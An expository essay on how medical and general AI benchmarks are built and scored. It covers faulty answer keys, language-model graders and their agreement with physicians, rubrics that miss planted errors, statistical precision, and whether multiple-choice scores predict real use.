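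In speculative decoding, one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. One question was how often the second model accepts a piece if the two models are identical. In theory the rate is exactly 1, but the answer key gave a rate below 1 because computer hardware introduces tiny rounding differences. A model that applied the theory correctly would therefore lose the point.

The corrections to this exam raised the scores of seven models by 8 to 12 points but did not reverse the order of any two. Gemini 3 Pro rose from 40% to 48%, and Grok 4.1 from 20% to 29%. Experts made the final decisions, but models had helped to find and repair the errors, which could have biased the new answer key towards the answers that models tend to give.

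Selecting questions for difficulty probably made the errors more common. The designers wanted questions that the models of the time could not answer, and a question with a wrong key looks difficult because a model that answers it correctly seems to fail. Suppose that a share e of the submitted questions have a wrong key, that models answer a share a of the sound questions correctly, and that they never match a wrong key. If the designers keep only the questions that models "fail", the share with a wrong key becomes

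e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − a)).

With e at 5% and a at 70%, 15% of the remaining questions have a wrong key. With a at 90%, the share is 34%. Better models therefore leave a higher share of wrong keys after this kind of filtering. Consultation benchmarks that select for difficulty run a similar risk. Zheng and colleagues, for example, dropped cases on which their screening models scored above 50%.

Older exams seem to have fewer errors, though the audits are not directly comparable. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's medical comparison, at least 65 questions, about 2% of the total, had wrong, outdated or disputable answer keys. The audit covered only questions that every model had missed, so the true number may be higher. Gao and colleagues argue that years of classroom use remove mistakes from a question. This is plausible because students tend to complain when they lose marks unfairly.

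If the answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly gets no credit for the question, while one bad criterion in a rubric of 17 usually takes away only a small part of its score. However, an expert who finds a wrong key can correct it by changing one letter or number. To correct a rubric that leaves out important advice, someone must first notice what is missing.

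## Can open answers be graded reliably?

Even with a good expert standard, each reply has to be graded against it. In consultation benchmarks, a language model usually does the grading, because experts can't read thousands of replies every time a company releases a new model. Answer matching makes grading easy when a question has one correct answer. Deciding whether three paragraphs of medical advice are good enough is harder, and the final score doesn't show whether a lost point was the tested model's mistake or the grader's.

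### Two ways to grade a full reply

MIRAGE scores a reply against what an expert wrote. Applied to the man with tingling fingers, its method would work like this:

1. The model being tested answers his message three separate times, because its replies vary.
2. A grader compares one of these replies with the expert's reply, such as "Come in for a blood test this afternoon." It reasons in writing, then rates the reply's accuracy, relevance, completeness and conciseness from 0 to 4.
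3. Two other graders do the same. Three replies and three graders give nine sets of ratings, which a program averages.

This leaves the grader to decide how much each difference from the expert's reply matters. HealthBench and ClinConsensus leave less to its judgement by checking rubric criteria one at a time:

1. The grader receives the conversation, the reply and a single criterion, such as "advises a prompt calcium test".
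2. It answers true or false. ClinConsensus also asks for a short reason, and counts an unreadable answer as false.
3. The grader starts afresh with the next criterion.
4. A program adds up the results. HealthBench's criteria are worth between −10 and 10 points, while ClinConsensus counts all 30 criteria equally.

The score therefore rests on a series of yes-or-no decisions, and a doctor can check each of them.

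In NOHARM, after one model has matched a reply's recommendations to the experts' list, a second model corrects the matches.

### Comparing graders with doctors

One way to check a grader is to have doctors mark some of the same replies. Wu and colleagues collected 1,410 labels from three physicians, each stating whether a reply covered a particular action fully, partly or not at all. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which, like Scott's pi, compares the observed agreement (Pₒ) with the agreement expected by chance (Pₑ): κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ). The two measures differ only in how they calculate Pₑ, which for kappa depends on how often each individual marker uses each verdict. Suppose two markers agree on 90% of criteria. If each marks half the criteria as met, Pₑ is 0.50 and kappa is 0.80. If each marks 90% as met, Pₑ is 0.82 and kappa is only 0.44. Wu and colleagues used a weighted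 version, in which confusing "fully" with "partly" counts as half a disagreement.

NOHARM's grader agreed with the physicians at an average kappa of 0.80, and the physicians agreed with each other at 0.78. Kappa was 0.82 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the second model and 0.80 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. For this task, the grader could therefore replace one of these physicians about as well as another physician could.

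The result doesn't mean that the grader is more accurate than the doctors. Two doctors will disagree whenever one of them slips, so a grader that makes fewer random slips can agree with each of them more often than they agree with each other. The labels also record only whether a reply contains a listed action, so they don't show how the grader treats unlisted advice.

Zheng and colleagues made a much larger comparison for ClinConsensus, checking three graders against two groups of physicians on 82,500 decisions about whether a reply met a criterion. They measured agreement with macro-F1, as OpenAI did when it checked HealthBench's grader, GPT-4.1, against physicians. Random marking would score about 0.5.

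| Marker | Agreement with first group of physicians | Agreement with second group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-8B, a small open model | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-8B trained on physicians' decisions | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| The other group of physicians | 0.77 | 0.77 |

GPT-5.1 graded no better than the far smaller Qwen3-8B, so a stronger model isn't necessarily a better grader. Training on physicians' decisions clearly helped. The test used replies from 11 models left out of the training, but the physicians had marked every model on the same 250 cases. The trained grader had therefore probably seen the same criteria applied to other replies, and its advantage may be smaller on new cases.

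### When graders agree with one another

For MIRAGE, Dongre and colleagues report how well their three graders, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, Qwen3-32B and Phi-4-reasoning, agreed with one another. Their Fleiss kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and can be used with more than two graders, was usually between 0.75 and 0.88.

That range covers only the identification task, in which the grader decides whether a name matches the expert's. This is close to answer matching, the easiest kind of grading. For management advice, Dongre and colleagues measured agreement between graders with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all graders rank the replies in the same order and 0 when there is no agreement. It was highest for accuracy and lowest for conciseness, at 0.64 to 0.73. They also ran each grader three times on the same replies, and its verdicts mostly stayed the same.

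These figures show that the graders apply their instructions consistently, but an Ask Extension expert might still give different marks. The three graders are models that learned from similar text, so they can share a mistake. For example, all three could give the same high mark to an answer that recommends a long treatment plan for a healthy tree.

Model graders can agree with one another more than doctors do. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.2 check the same HealthBench criteria. The kappa between any two models was 0.71 to 0.80, compared with about 0.4 between physicians in Borgohain and Mariathas's analysis. The two studies used different replies and a different mix of criteria, so the comparison is only suggestive.

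The graders agreed much more on specific criteria than on generic ones. Agreement was 0.75 to 0.82 on criteria written for one question, and 0.31 to 0.61 on criteria shared by many questions. A grader can look for a calcium test in the text, but it must rely on its own medical knowledge to decide whether a reply is broadly "accurate".

### Do graders reward length?

A longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion, so length can raise a score even if the grader doesn't make the mistake of rewarding the extra words themselves. In ClinConsensus, the correlation of reply length was only 0.04 with the share of criteria met and 0.06 with the main score, which gives credit only from the tenth criterion onwards. The correlation with the main score rose to 0.21 once Zheng and colleagues allowed for differences between models and between cases. The effect is modest, and some of it presumably comes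 from useful content.

A better test adds words without adding content. Farrow and colleagues cite one such experiment on HealthBench, in which irrelevant additions changed scores far less than negating sentences did. Checking criteria one at a time therefore seems fairly resistant to simple padding.

NOHARM's ranking hardly changed under a length penalty, which lowers a reply's recall in proportion to how far the reply exceeds the longest reference answer derived from the experts. But every model in this check had been prompted to write about 200 words, so there was little excess length to penalise. The check therefore shows that length doesn't drive this ranking, but not that the penalty would correct a ranking that length had distorted.

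MIRAGE's graders score conciseness directly, but they agreed on it less than on any other quality. They gave GPT-4.1 the highest average conciseness score, although Dongre and colleagues use its long reply about the damaged tree as an example of saying too much.

### Do graders favour their own family?

A grader might prefer replies from its own model or a close relative, perhaps because they share a style. A high mark from a related grader doesn't prove this, since the related model may simply be better. The test is whether the grader exceeds the experts' marks by more for its own family than for other models:

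bias = (G_own − E_own) − (G_others − E_others)

Here G is the grader's average mark and E is the experts' average mark for the same replies. ClinConsensus has the data for this calculation, because physicians marked replies from GPT-5.2 and two Qwen models.

A weaker test is to use a grader from a different model family. When the trained Qwen3-8B replaced GPT-5.1 as the grader on ClinConsensus, Qwen3.5 Plus rose into the top three. The Qwen grader may favour Qwen models, or its ranking may be more accurate, since it agreed better with physicians. Alibaba, which makes Qwen, built both the benchmark and this grader. GPT-5.2 came first under both graders, so its lead can't be due only to an OpenAI grader favouring OpenAI models.

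MIRAGE's results suggest that graders don't always favor models from their own developer. When Alibaba's Qwen3-32B graded management advice, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-32B lost to GPT-4o by 0.68 to 0.69, based on scores calculated from each grader's ratings. The Qwen model won by 0.73 to 0.71 when DeepSeek-R1-Distill graded, and the two practically tied when Phi-4-reasoning did. On NOHARM, OpenAI's models scored highest among the general models even when Claude or Gemini did the grading.

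These benchmarks show little sign that graders strongly favour models from their own family, perhaps because grading against an expert standard depends less on taste. But replacing one model grader with another can't reveal a preference that all language models share. If they all favour the way language models write, every model grader will overrate models' answers relative to physicians' answers, and only experts' own marks can reveal that bias.

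### Advice that a reply only implies

NOHARM's grader gives little credit for implied advice, and ClinConsensus gives an idea of how much such strictness can matter. GPT-5.1 marked 36.9% of criteria as met, while the two groups of physicians marked 51.0% and 54.3%. Together with the macro-F1 scores, these rates imply that GPT-5.1 rejected 35% to 40% of the criteria that physicians accepted, but accepted only about a tenth of those they rejected.

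Implied advice probably explains a large share of these rejections, though not all of them. In one case, a patient with diabetes had chest tightness and had nearly fainted. Claude Opus 4.6 described the warning signs in general terms without giving exact thresholds for seeking emergency care, and the two groups of physicians disagreed on many of the criteria. A grader that always requires an explicit statement will agree with the stricter physicians.

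Strict grading makes sense when the reader is a patient. The man with tingling fingers may not infer from "low calcium can be serious" that he should go to an emergency department if his hands begin to cramp. A doctor can fill in the rest, so strictness is less appropriate for answers written to a colleague. Since doctors often write briefly to each other, strict grading may also lower their scores more than it lowers models' scores.

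### Errors that no criterion foresaw

A rubric contains only what its writers thought of. A reply to the man with tingling fingers could recommend the calcium test, list every emergency symptom, and then tell him to take ten times the safe dose of calcium tablets. Unless a criterion covers the dose, the reply gets full marks. Farrow and colleagues measured how often this happens by planting errors in otherwise unchanged replies:

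1. OpenAI's o3 answers a question from the benchmark.
2. Two models each decide which of 13 types of error could fit the reply. A dosage error, for example, needs a drug. The experiment goes ahead with a type only if both models agree.
3. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite inserts one error without using the rubric.
4. A program checks that the edit stayed within set limits. Another model checks that the error is present and could affect diagnosis or treatment.
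5. The benchmark's usual grader marks the original and the altered reply separately, using the benchmark's own rubric.

Twelve reviewers, including doctors, medical students and other clinicians, examined 117 of the HealthBench pairs, two to each pair. In 80% of reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or the patient's care. The two reviewers agreed on 69% of pairs. Most of the disagreement concerned four types of error, including invented evidence and overconfidence, which may mislead a reader without changing the treatment.

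The third benchmark in the study was LiveMedBench, with its questions from medical forums.

| Benchmark | Original scored higher | Same score | Altered reply scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% |
| LiveMedBench | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% |
| HealthBench Professional | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% |

On all three benchmarks, the planted error usually left the score unchanged. The first column overstates how many errors the rubrics caught, because the grader sometimes raised the score of the worse reply by chance and must sometimes have lowered it by chance too. When Farrow and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade the HealthBench pairs again on another day, 13% of the pairs moved to a different column, although the column totals hardly changed.

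HealthBench Professional did worst, probably because it has only about two criteria per task, compared with 11 in HealthBench. Most models outscored physicians on this benchmark. The comparison isn't necessarily biased, since the rubrics would be as likely to miss a wrong dose from a physician as from a model. But a high score is very weak evidence that a reply is free of dangerous mistakes.

The type of error mattered a great deal. These are the results for eight of the 13 types on HealthBench:

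| Planted error | Original scored higher | Altered reply scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Telling a patient to wait who needs care | 72.8% | 3.7% |
| Wrong treatment | 60.5% | 5.6% |
| Treatment unsafe for this patient | 56.7% | 4.6% |
| Leaving out a critical step | 33.6% | 10.6% |
| Wrong diagnosis | 31.3% | 12.7% |
| Wrong dose | 19.9% | 11.6% |
| Invented evidence | 18.8% | 15.6% |
| Wrong numerical threshold | 15.8% | 12.3% |

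Rubric writers can foresee that a model might tell someone with chest pain to wait, but they can't list every wrong dose of every drug it might mention. The reviewers strongly agreed that wrong doses and thresholds could change a patient's care, yet the rubrics hardly detected these errors.

HealthBench questions with longer rubrics had fewer tied scores, but beyond a point the extra criteria did not make the original answer more likely to win. A criterion about the fact that is wrong does help. Farrow and colleagues showed this with 490 pairs of correct and false answers from MedHallu, a collection of medical errors. They measured the share of pairs in which the correct answer scored higher, counting ties as half. With detailed rubrics, this share was 0.79 on the hardest pairs. Without the criteria that check specific facts, it fell to 0.66, and tied scores rose from 4% of pairs to 39%.

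Errors were also harder to detect in longer replies. In another run, where a different model planted the errors, the original beat the altered version in 31% of pairs when o3 wrote the reply and in 47% when OpenBioLLM-70B, a much weaker medical model, wrote it. OpenBioLLM-70B's replies were less than half as long as o3's. Differences in length explained roughly two-fifths of the variation in this rate between the models that wrote the replies.

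Planted errors may differ from those models make on their own, and o3's original replies may have contained mistakes. The experiment therefore shows that the score often wouldn't reveal a dangerous reply, but not how often high-scoring replies are dangerous.

### Which remedies work?

Using several graders reduces random error but doesn't make up for what their shared rubric omits. If the rubric doesn't mention the dose, for example, it doesn't direct any of the graders to check it. On 2,039 HealthBench pairs of original and altered replies, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each preferred the altered reply in about 9% of cases, and GLM 5.2 did so in 17%. A majority vote favoured the altered reply in only 6% of pairs, but it favoured the original in just 34%, fewer than Gemini did alone, and the other 60% were ties.

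Negative criteria clearly affect scores, since in MedRealMM they determined whether Claude or the treating doctors ranked first. HealthBench also has negative criteria, but grading with them still missed most of the planted errors. When Farrow and colleagues added a criterion for each of the 13 types of error they had planted, the grader caught 91% of invented evidence, 86% of needlessly urgent advice and 62% of wrong treatments. This was a favourable test, because the new criteria described exactly those types of error. The grader also often flagged real studies as invented, especially those published after its training data ended.

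Searching for evidence can catch errors that nobody foresaw. Farrow and colleagues had a model split replies into separate claims, search for each one and judge whether the results supported it. They tested this on 380 pairs, each containing an original reply and a version with a planted error, that had tied on rubric scores. The model isolated the planted error in 88.7% of the pairs and found no support for it in 87.5% of those, so it caught about 78% of the errors. It also flagged something in 55% of the original replies. Some of those flags may have been correct, but an expert would have to review more than half of the original replies to check.

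NOHARM counts an error as severe only if three doctors all rate it as severe. This rule addresses a different problem, doubt about the expert standard. Suppose each doctor independently recognises a severe error 90% of the time and overrates a moderate one as severe 20% of the time. All three will then recognise a severe error 73% of the time and overrate a moderate one less than 1% of the time. The rule therefore prevents most false alarms but downgrades some severe errors. It can't help if the grader misreads the reply.

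Two remedies have the best evidence. Specific factual criteria helped graders tell right answers from wrong ones, and training the grader on physicians' decisions brought its marks closer to theirs. A trained grader still assesses only the criterion it is given, so like any other grader, it would miss an overdose that no criterion covers.

### Are scores comparable after the grader changes?

Companies withdraw old models, so benchmarks often outlast the models that grade them. A new grader can then change a tested model's score even though its replies are the same. On ClinConsensus, the two graders' scores differed by 8.7 percentage points on average, and GPT-5.1 gave every model the lower score. GPT-5.1's scores for the best and worst of the 11 models were only 12.5 points apart. Someone who compared one model's score from the old grader with another model's score from the new grader could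 easily mistake the change of grader for progress.

Subtracting 8.7 points from the more lenient scores would not fix this, because the difference varied between models. The two rankings put ten of the 55 pairs of models in opposite orders (Kendall's tau = 0.64).

When the grader changes, it is safer to have the new one mark all the old replies again, including those written by physicians. Grading replies that experts have already marked would also show whether the new grader is more accurate or just more generous. GPT-5.4 assigned the later HealthBench Professional scores reported in *InclusionMed*, and OpenAI uses the same grader for that benchmark. A change of grader therefore can't explain why newer models have moved further ahead of the physicians' score of 43.7.

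## When is multiple choice still the better test?

Multiple choice is the better test when each question has one defensible answer and the aim is to measure precisely what a model knows across a wide field. A new grader can change every score on a consultation benchmark, but the answer to a multiple-choice question about the thyroid stays the same whichever program marks it. Medical schools accept the same trade-off when they use multiple-choice exams, even though doctors don't get a list of options when they see patients.

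### What a fixed list of options makes possible

*Stop Worrying about Multiple-Choice* lists the format's practical advantages for human exams. The questions are cheap to develop, the instructions are simple, and automatic scoring avoids disagreements between markers. Balepur and colleagues criticise the format at length but still advise against abandoning it. They argue that tests that judge replies to ordinary users' requests are hard to extend to every field, hard to reproduce and easy to game. A model can't gain a point on the thyroid question by writing a long, confident reply, because only the letter it chooses is scored.

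Scores are reproducible only if everyone runs the test the same way. A model's answers can change if a researcher alters the option labels, rewords the instructions, or reads the model's letter probabilities instead of its written answer. But a researcher can publish the exact prompt and settings, which is easier than preserving a commercial grader that its maker may withdraw.

Multiple-choice benchmarks also cover more of each field. MMLU-Pro has about 860 questions per field on average, while NOHARM has ten cases per specialty. Ten cases can cover only a few of the diseases that a cardiologist or neurologist treats.

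A wrong answer can also reveal a specific gap in what a model has learned. One distractor in the thyroid question is an artery that branches from the external carotid and supplies the upper part of the thyroid. A model that picks it may have learned which arteries supply the gland but not how to tell the upper one from the lower one. If it makes the same mistake on related questions, its developer knows what to fix. A low rubric score is harder to trace to one cause.

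### How precise is each score?

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample of all the questions that its designers could have asked. A different sample would give a slightly different score. If a model answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, the standard error, which measures the typical size of that chance variation, is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n).

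At 70% accuracy, the standard error is 0.4 percentage points with MMLU-Pro's 12,032 questions and 4.6 points with 100. The 95% margin of error is about twice as large, so 100 questions are too few to distinguish a score of 70% from one of 75%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against relying on this kind of formula with fewer than a few hundred questions. If a model answers all 20 questions on a test correctly, for example, the formula wrongly gives a standard error of zero.

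The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. NOHARM's 1,100 items are 100 cases in 11 forms each. A model that gives bad advice about one form of the melanoma case will probably give bad advice about the others, so the extra forms add little information.

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains the usual correction. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between cases and not from differences between forms of the same case. With B forms of each case,

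design effect = 1 + ρ(B − 1)

effective number of items = total number of items / design effect.

Wu and colleagues report a ρ of 0.5 to 0.85 for NOHARM. The other two rows show the extremes.

| ρ | Design effect | Effective number of items |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (forms of a case are no more alike than different cases) | 1 | 1,100 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 183 |
| 0.85 | 9.5 | 116 |
| 1 (all forms of a case get the same score) | 11 | 100 |

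NOHARM's items therefore carry about as much information as 116 to 183 independent ones. Wu and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole cases when they calculate their margins of error. The variants help test whether a model's advice is stable, but they add little precision to its average score.

Other large tests have the same problem. Miller found that allowing for groups of related questions tripled the standard error on DROP, which asks several questions about each passage, and nearly doubled it on MGSM, which repeats the same mathematics problems in several languages. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, draws about 45 questions from each underlying rule. Its thousands of questions provide only as much information as about 130 independent ones, and allowing for this raises the margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 points. The benchmark therefore cannot distinguish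 between three leading models that score within one point of each other.

Comparing only the number of questions understates the precision of consultation benchmarks, because a multiple-choice question scores either 0 or 1, while a rubric gives credit for partly good replies. If scores on single cases had a standard deviation of 20 points (an invented figure), 100 independent cases would give a standard error of 2 points, the same as about 525 multiple-choice questions at 70% accuracy. MMLU-Pro would still be about five times as precise as those 100 cases, rather than the eleven times suggested by the question counts. Its smaller margin of error doesn't make its questions relevant to the people who will use the model.

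Miller recommends comparing two models by giving both the same questions and analysing the differences question by question. This removes the variation that arises because some questions are hard for both models. In his example, about 1,000 questions are enough to detect a real difference of three points 80% of the time, if chance variation between a model's own attempts is negligible. If that variation is as large as he assumes elsewhere, and each model attempts each question once, the number rises to about 3,900.

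Under the same assumptions, Miller could reliably detect a difference of 13 points or more on a test of 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, with one attempt per question, and 7.5 points or more with ten. A multiple-choice test therefore has to be large to be precise. A consultation benchmark can also be large, and MedRealMM has 5,620 cases, but each case needs its own rubric.

### What exams have shown about people

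Students who do well on multiple-choice questions also tend to do well when they write their own answers. The review *Should essays and other “open-ended”-type questions retain a place* cites a meta-analysis by Michael Rodriguez that found a correlation of 0.92 across 21 studies in which both formats asked the same questions, and 0.85 across 35 studies in which the questions differed. The review also cites a comparison of multiple choice with written problems in managing a patient. Both formats seemed to measure the same aspects of clinical competence, but multiple choice did so more efficiently and reliably.

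*Effects of response format on achievement and aptitude assessment results* gives a lower figure from the same meta-analysis, an uncorrected average of 0.67. The likely reason for the gap is measurement error, which lowers the observed correlation. Researchers often estimate what it would be without that error:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2).

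If both tests had a reliability of 0.75, correcting for measurement error would raise an observed correlation of 0.67 to 0.89. The corrected figure is the right one for deciding whether two formats measure the same ability, but the uncorrected one better describes how well a student's score on one exam predicts the score on the other.

A high correlation between the two formats means that they rank students similarly, but students can still get different marks on each. Options can raise marks through cueing, which *Use of very short answer questions compared to multiple choice questions* defines as answering from hints in the question or its options instead of from knowledge. The paper adds that multiple choice encourages students to study for recognition, so the format may affect what they learn as well as their marks.

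Medical schools have tried to avoid cueing while keeping marking cheap by using very-short-answer questions, in which the student types one to four words and a computer can mark most of the answers. Sam, Hameed and colleagues (2016), in *Validity of very short answer versus single best answer questions*, piloted the format with 266 medical students. They didn't use longer written answers because examiners can't mark enough of them to test the whole curriculum in a large class. *Very short answer questions vs. multiple choice questions in health professions education* (Sher, Arshad and colleagues, 2026) also describes the format as a promising way to reduce cueing while keeping computer marking.

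According to *Identifying academic success and underperformance*, very-short-answer questions tend to separate strong students from weak ones better than multiple-choice questions do. They take longer to answer, so fewer fit into an exam, but fewer may be needed. Most of this drawback disappears with language models, which don't get tired or have exam timetables. For questions with one short correct answer, answer matching therefore gives most of the benefits of multiple choice without the options.

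The strongest evidence for multiple choice in medical education comes from research on how well exams predict students' work with patients. *Do coursework summative assessments predict clinical performance?*, a systematic review, found a positive relationship between exam scores and clinical performance in all four studies of exams made up of multiple-choice, matching and short-answer questions. The two studies of exams that included long essays found no significant relationship. One short-question exam explained 29% of the variation in clinical performance, but another explained only 3% (correlations of 0.54 and 0.18). The review includes too few studies to show that short questions predict clinical performance better than essays do, but it supports the claim that they can predict it.

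### Why the evidence from students may not apply to models

A medical student who can pick the damaged artery from a list has usually attended lectures, dissected a neck and talked to patients. The exam tests one part of that training, but its score predicts the rest because students tend to learn the parts together. A developer can train a model on many exam questions without giving it as much practice answering patients, so its score may rise without its advice improving.

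The ability to choose answers also predicts the ability to produce them less well in models than in students. Balepur and colleagues cite research showing that models are inconsistent between the two tasks and may reject an answer they wrote themselves. Students make such mistakes too, but the correlations above show that in most exams, students who are better at one task tend to be better at the other.

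The order in which tasks become difficult can also differ between models and people. In *Automated Benchmark Generation from Domain Guidelines Informed by Bloom's Taxonomy*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) wrote questions at several levels of an educational scale that runs from remembering facts to more complex thinking. On questions about teaching, GPT-4o scored 88% at the "analyse" level, 71% at "remember" and 48% at "apply". A teacher would expect a student who can analyse a problem to have mastered the lower levels first. The wording of the options may partly explain this pattern, since those at the "analyse" level list pros and cons, which gives the model more information.

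Models also resemble one another more than students do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, and this tendency is stronger among accurate models. A correlation across twelve models is therefore based on less independent evidence than one across twelve students, especially if several models come from the same company.

### Do cheap tests rank models as users do?

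MixEval (2024) is the best-known evidence that exam-style questions can produce nearly the same ranking of models as users' votes, at least if the questions' topics match what users ask. It collected real users' queries from the web and matched each one to a similar question from existing benchmarks, some multiple-choice and some short-answer. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.96 with Chatbot Arena (later LMArena), a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous replies. However, these votes measure which reply users prefer, not whether an expert would approve of it.

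More recent comparisons are mixed and often very small. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) ranked models by their performance in longer conversations in European languages. Kendall's tau between this ranking and others was 0.60 for LMArena and 0.40 for GPQA Diamond, based on the five models with results on both. Five models form only ten pairs, so LMArena matched the conversation ranking on eight pairs and GPQA Diamond on seven, a difference of one pair.

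*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) compared the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming. A single factor accounted for 90% of the variation in scores, so a model that did well on one benchmark usually did well on the rest. But the correlation between MMLU-Pro and HumanEval, a programming test, was only 0.04. That figure may come from only a few models, because not every model had both scores. If it is accurate, someone choosing a programming assistant would learn almost nothing from MMLU-Pro.

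Simple arithmetic shows why a high correlation across many models can hide disagreement about the best ones. Suppose that a model's score on each test is the sum of a general ability, which both tests measure, and a part specific to that test. If the specific parts are independent and vary equally on both tests, then

correlation = variance of general ability / (variance of general ability + variance of the specific part).

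In a group of models ranging from small and old to large and new, general ability might have a standard deviation of 15 points, and the part of the score specific to each test might have one of 4 points (both figures are invented). The correlation between two such tests would be 225/(225 + 16), or 0.93. Among the leading models, general ability might have a standard deviation of only 3 points, and the correlation between the same two tests would be 9/(9 + 16), or 0.36.

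The two formats agreed less on AgMMU than in medicine and law, perhaps partly because most of the models had similar multiple-choice scores on AgMMU. A hospital could therefore use an exam to narrow thirty models to five, then have its experts compare only those five on real consultations.

Even tests of the same subject rank some pairs of models differently. In *Benchmark^2* (2026), the ranking on the contest problems of AIME 2024 had a tau of 0.62 to 0.71 with other mathematics benchmarks, so 14% to 19% of pairs came out in the opposite order. Some of this is sampling error, because AIME is a small test. The correlations are also uncertain. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026), which collects such results for AI agents, reports a correlation of 0.69 from 20 data points, with a plausible range from 0.35 to 0.87.

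### Which faults can be repaired?

Balepur and colleagues distinguish faults in particular sets of questions, which careful designers can repair, from faults that come with the format.

| Fault | Where it lies | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Questions leak into training data | Questions | Write new ones regularly |
| No option is right, or several are | Questions | Follow educators' writing rules and have people check |
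| Options give the answer away | Questions | Take all options from one source; penalise wrong guesses |
| Models score too high to separate | Questions | Find or write harder questions |
| Experts could defend several options | Format | Ask for a justification and give partial credit |
| The model chooses an answer but doesn't produce one | Format | Remove the options |
| Few users ask for a choice from a list | Format | Use tests that resemble their requests |

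This division is mostly convincing, although leaks are hard to fix permanently because every published test eventually becomes old. Penalties for wrong answers deserve wider use. With four options, deducting a third of a point for each wrong answer makes the expected gain from blind guessing zero, because 1/4 − 3/4 × 1/3 = 0. If the model may also decline to answer, the test starts to measure whether it declines the questions it would probably get wrong.

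The *BenchMarker* audit suggests that poor writing is the most urgent fault. Balepur and colleagues used models to check questions against 19 rules from education, such as having one clearly correct option and plausible distractors. Ten models averaged 75% on questions that broke at least two rules and 83% on the others. Removing shortcuts had left the ranking unchanged, but removing the faulty questions moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from third place to first and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from second to fourth, though the top two models ended less than half a point apart.

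Questions from student exams broke fewer rules than those written by models or online workers, but they are easier to find online, often as flashcards or on tutoring sites. The audit found 45% of its MMLU sample on the web, and models scored 85% on those questions against 75% on the rest. The models may have memorized the questions found online, or those questions may be easier.

Asking models to repair bad questions did not work well. Balepur and colleagues gave three models the errors detected in TruthfulQA questions and asked them to fix the questions. The share of questions with at least two errors fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but more than half of the rewritten questions had a new error. Questions that experts wrote with help from models had fewer faults than most, so a human editor still seems necessary.

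Another way to fix multiple choice is to let several options be correct. *SATA-BENCH* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,604 questions that tell the model to select all the options that apply. A question with ten options has more than a thousand possible selections, so blind guessing almost never succeeds. The best of 27 models, OpenAI's o3, chose exactly the right set 41.8% of the time.

That score sounds worse than it is, because one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. A model that judged each of ten options correctly 92% of the time, independently, would get the full set right only 43% of the time. Non-experts scored 17.9%. The models' errors are more informative than the overall score, because nearly all the models selected too few options. Telling three of them how many options were correct raised their average score from 33% to 54%.

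Xu and colleagues suspect that models stop too early because they are mostly trained and tested on questions with one right answer. Many of the questions in their study involve labelling long documents, such as identifying the subjects of a law, so the omissions on NOHARM may have a different cause.

Fields without exams can use professional guidelines instead. Chen and colleagues did this for diet, teaching and the care of stroke patients, in four steps:

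1. A model extracts recommended practices from a guide, such as starting each class by revisiting the students' earlier predictions. Experts check the practices.
2. GPT-4o-mini writes a short scenario in which somebody fails to follow one practice, without naming it.
3. The question asks which practice the person neglected. The wrong options are other practices from the same field.
4. A model rewrites the options so that the question tests remembering, understanding, applying or analysing.

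Taking the distractors from the same field should make style less of a clue. Experts judged 96% of a sample of 150 scenarios acceptable. The method produced about 20,000 questions per field, but they are based on only 36 practices in teaching, 52 in caregiving and 55 in diet. Another thousand scenarios about the same 36 practices would hardly improve an estimate of how much a model knows about teaching in general.

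Chen and colleagues left out the two highest levels of the scale, evaluating and creating, because they think multiple choice can't validly test them. A dietitian works at those levels when designing a week of meals for a particular patient. Multiple choice can test whether a model recognises that a plan breaks a guideline, but not whether it can write a plan that follows one.

Asking models to justify their answers comes closest to repairing the multiple-choice format itself. Balepur and colleagues give the example of a model that is asked what heat, light and sound are forms of. It picks "fuel", but its explanation correctly says that all three are forms of energy. The model knew the answer and chose the wrong option, which a grader who saw only the letter would miss. Other models choose the right option but explain it badly, which reveals a lucky guess or a gap in their knowledge.

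However, somebody has to grade the explanation, which adds the cost and uncertainty that multiple choice avoids. A reasonable compromise is to compare all models by the answer letters they choose and have experts read explanations for a random sample of questions, including some that the models answered correctly.

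## Do benchmark scores predict what happens when people use the model?

Suppose the man with tingling fingers asks a chatbot for help. He decides what to tell it, the model replies, and he decides what to do about the reply. Both kinds of benchmark score only the reply. Their scores predict how he will fare only if the other two steps go well, or at least equally well with every model. To test this, researchers have given people a model and scored what they did with it.

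### Exam questions turned into conversations

For *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) paid online workers to answer 396 MMLU questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each participant answered three questions alone and nine while chatting with either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. On those nine, some participants used the chatbot from the start, while others first tried each question themselves. Participants earned ten cents for each correct answer. The published data include 7,336 conversations. The researchers also tested each model on every question 50 times without a user.

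A model's accuracy when tested alone was a poor predictor of its users' accuracy. The two differed by an average of 21 percentage points when the model could answer only with a letter, as on many leaderboards, and by 10 points when it could write freely and another model picked out its choice. About half of the gap therefore came from how the researchers ran the multiple-choice test, and a developer can remove that half without recruiting participants.

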